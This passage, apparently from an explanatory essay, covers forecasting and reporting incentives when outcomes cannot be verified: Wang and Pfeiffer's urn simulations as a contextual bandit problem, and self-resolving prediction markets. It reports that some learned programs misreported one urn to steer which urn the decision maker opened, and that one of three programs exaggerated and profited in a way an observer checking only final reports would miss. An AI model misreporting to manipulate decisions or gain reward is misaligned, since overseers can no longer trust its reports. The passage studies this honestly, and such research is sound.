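Computer scientists call a repeated choice of this kind a contextual bandit problem. In each round the decision maker sees some clues, picks an action and learns only that action's result. In Wang and Pfeiffer's urn simulations, the decision maker opened the favoured urn 90% of the time and weighted the scores to match. The programs' reports became accurate for both urns, even though the decision maker opened only one per round.

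When the decision maker always opened the favoured urn, a single program still learned to report honestly in most runs. Wang and Pfeiffer take this as a sign that profitable misreports are hard to find by gradual adjustment. The programs' design probably helped too, because each used one simple formula in every round, so what it learned from opened urns also determined its reports on closed ones. In other runs, the program learned to under-report one urn after drawing a red ball from the other, which led the decision maker to open the urn it had drawn from. After a blue ball, getting that urn opened required a larger misreport, which no program learned to make.

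When three programs took turns, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns. The other two corrected most of this, so the final reports were fairly accurate, but the first program earned much more than they did. An observer who checked only the final reports would not have noticed the exaggeration.

### Scoring against a later forecast

If a question will never resolve, an organizer can score forecasts against the report of somebody who knows more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that does this. People report one at a time and see all earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns the improvement in expected log score over the previous report, calculated as if the final report were the true probability.

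Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 0.7 probability and expects the final report to be either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances, depending on what later traders know. Those average to 0.7, so the trader's best report is 0.7, just as it would be if the true answer decided the payment. The trader's report could mislead the final trader, but its influence shrinks as more people with their own information report in between.

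The main assumption is that, given the true answer, each trader's information is independent of the others'. The traders must also share the same starting beliefs and update them rationally. If they have all read the same mistaken article, the final report will repeat the mistake, and the market will reward traders for agreeing with it. The same could happen with several language models trained on much the same text. For a question about 2080, later traders may know little more than earlier ones.

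There is little practical evidence for markets that settle on their own forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a replication market that its organizers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so the case doesn't show that people would forecast honestly without that expectation. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and settling the market on that evidence instead of on the last forecast.
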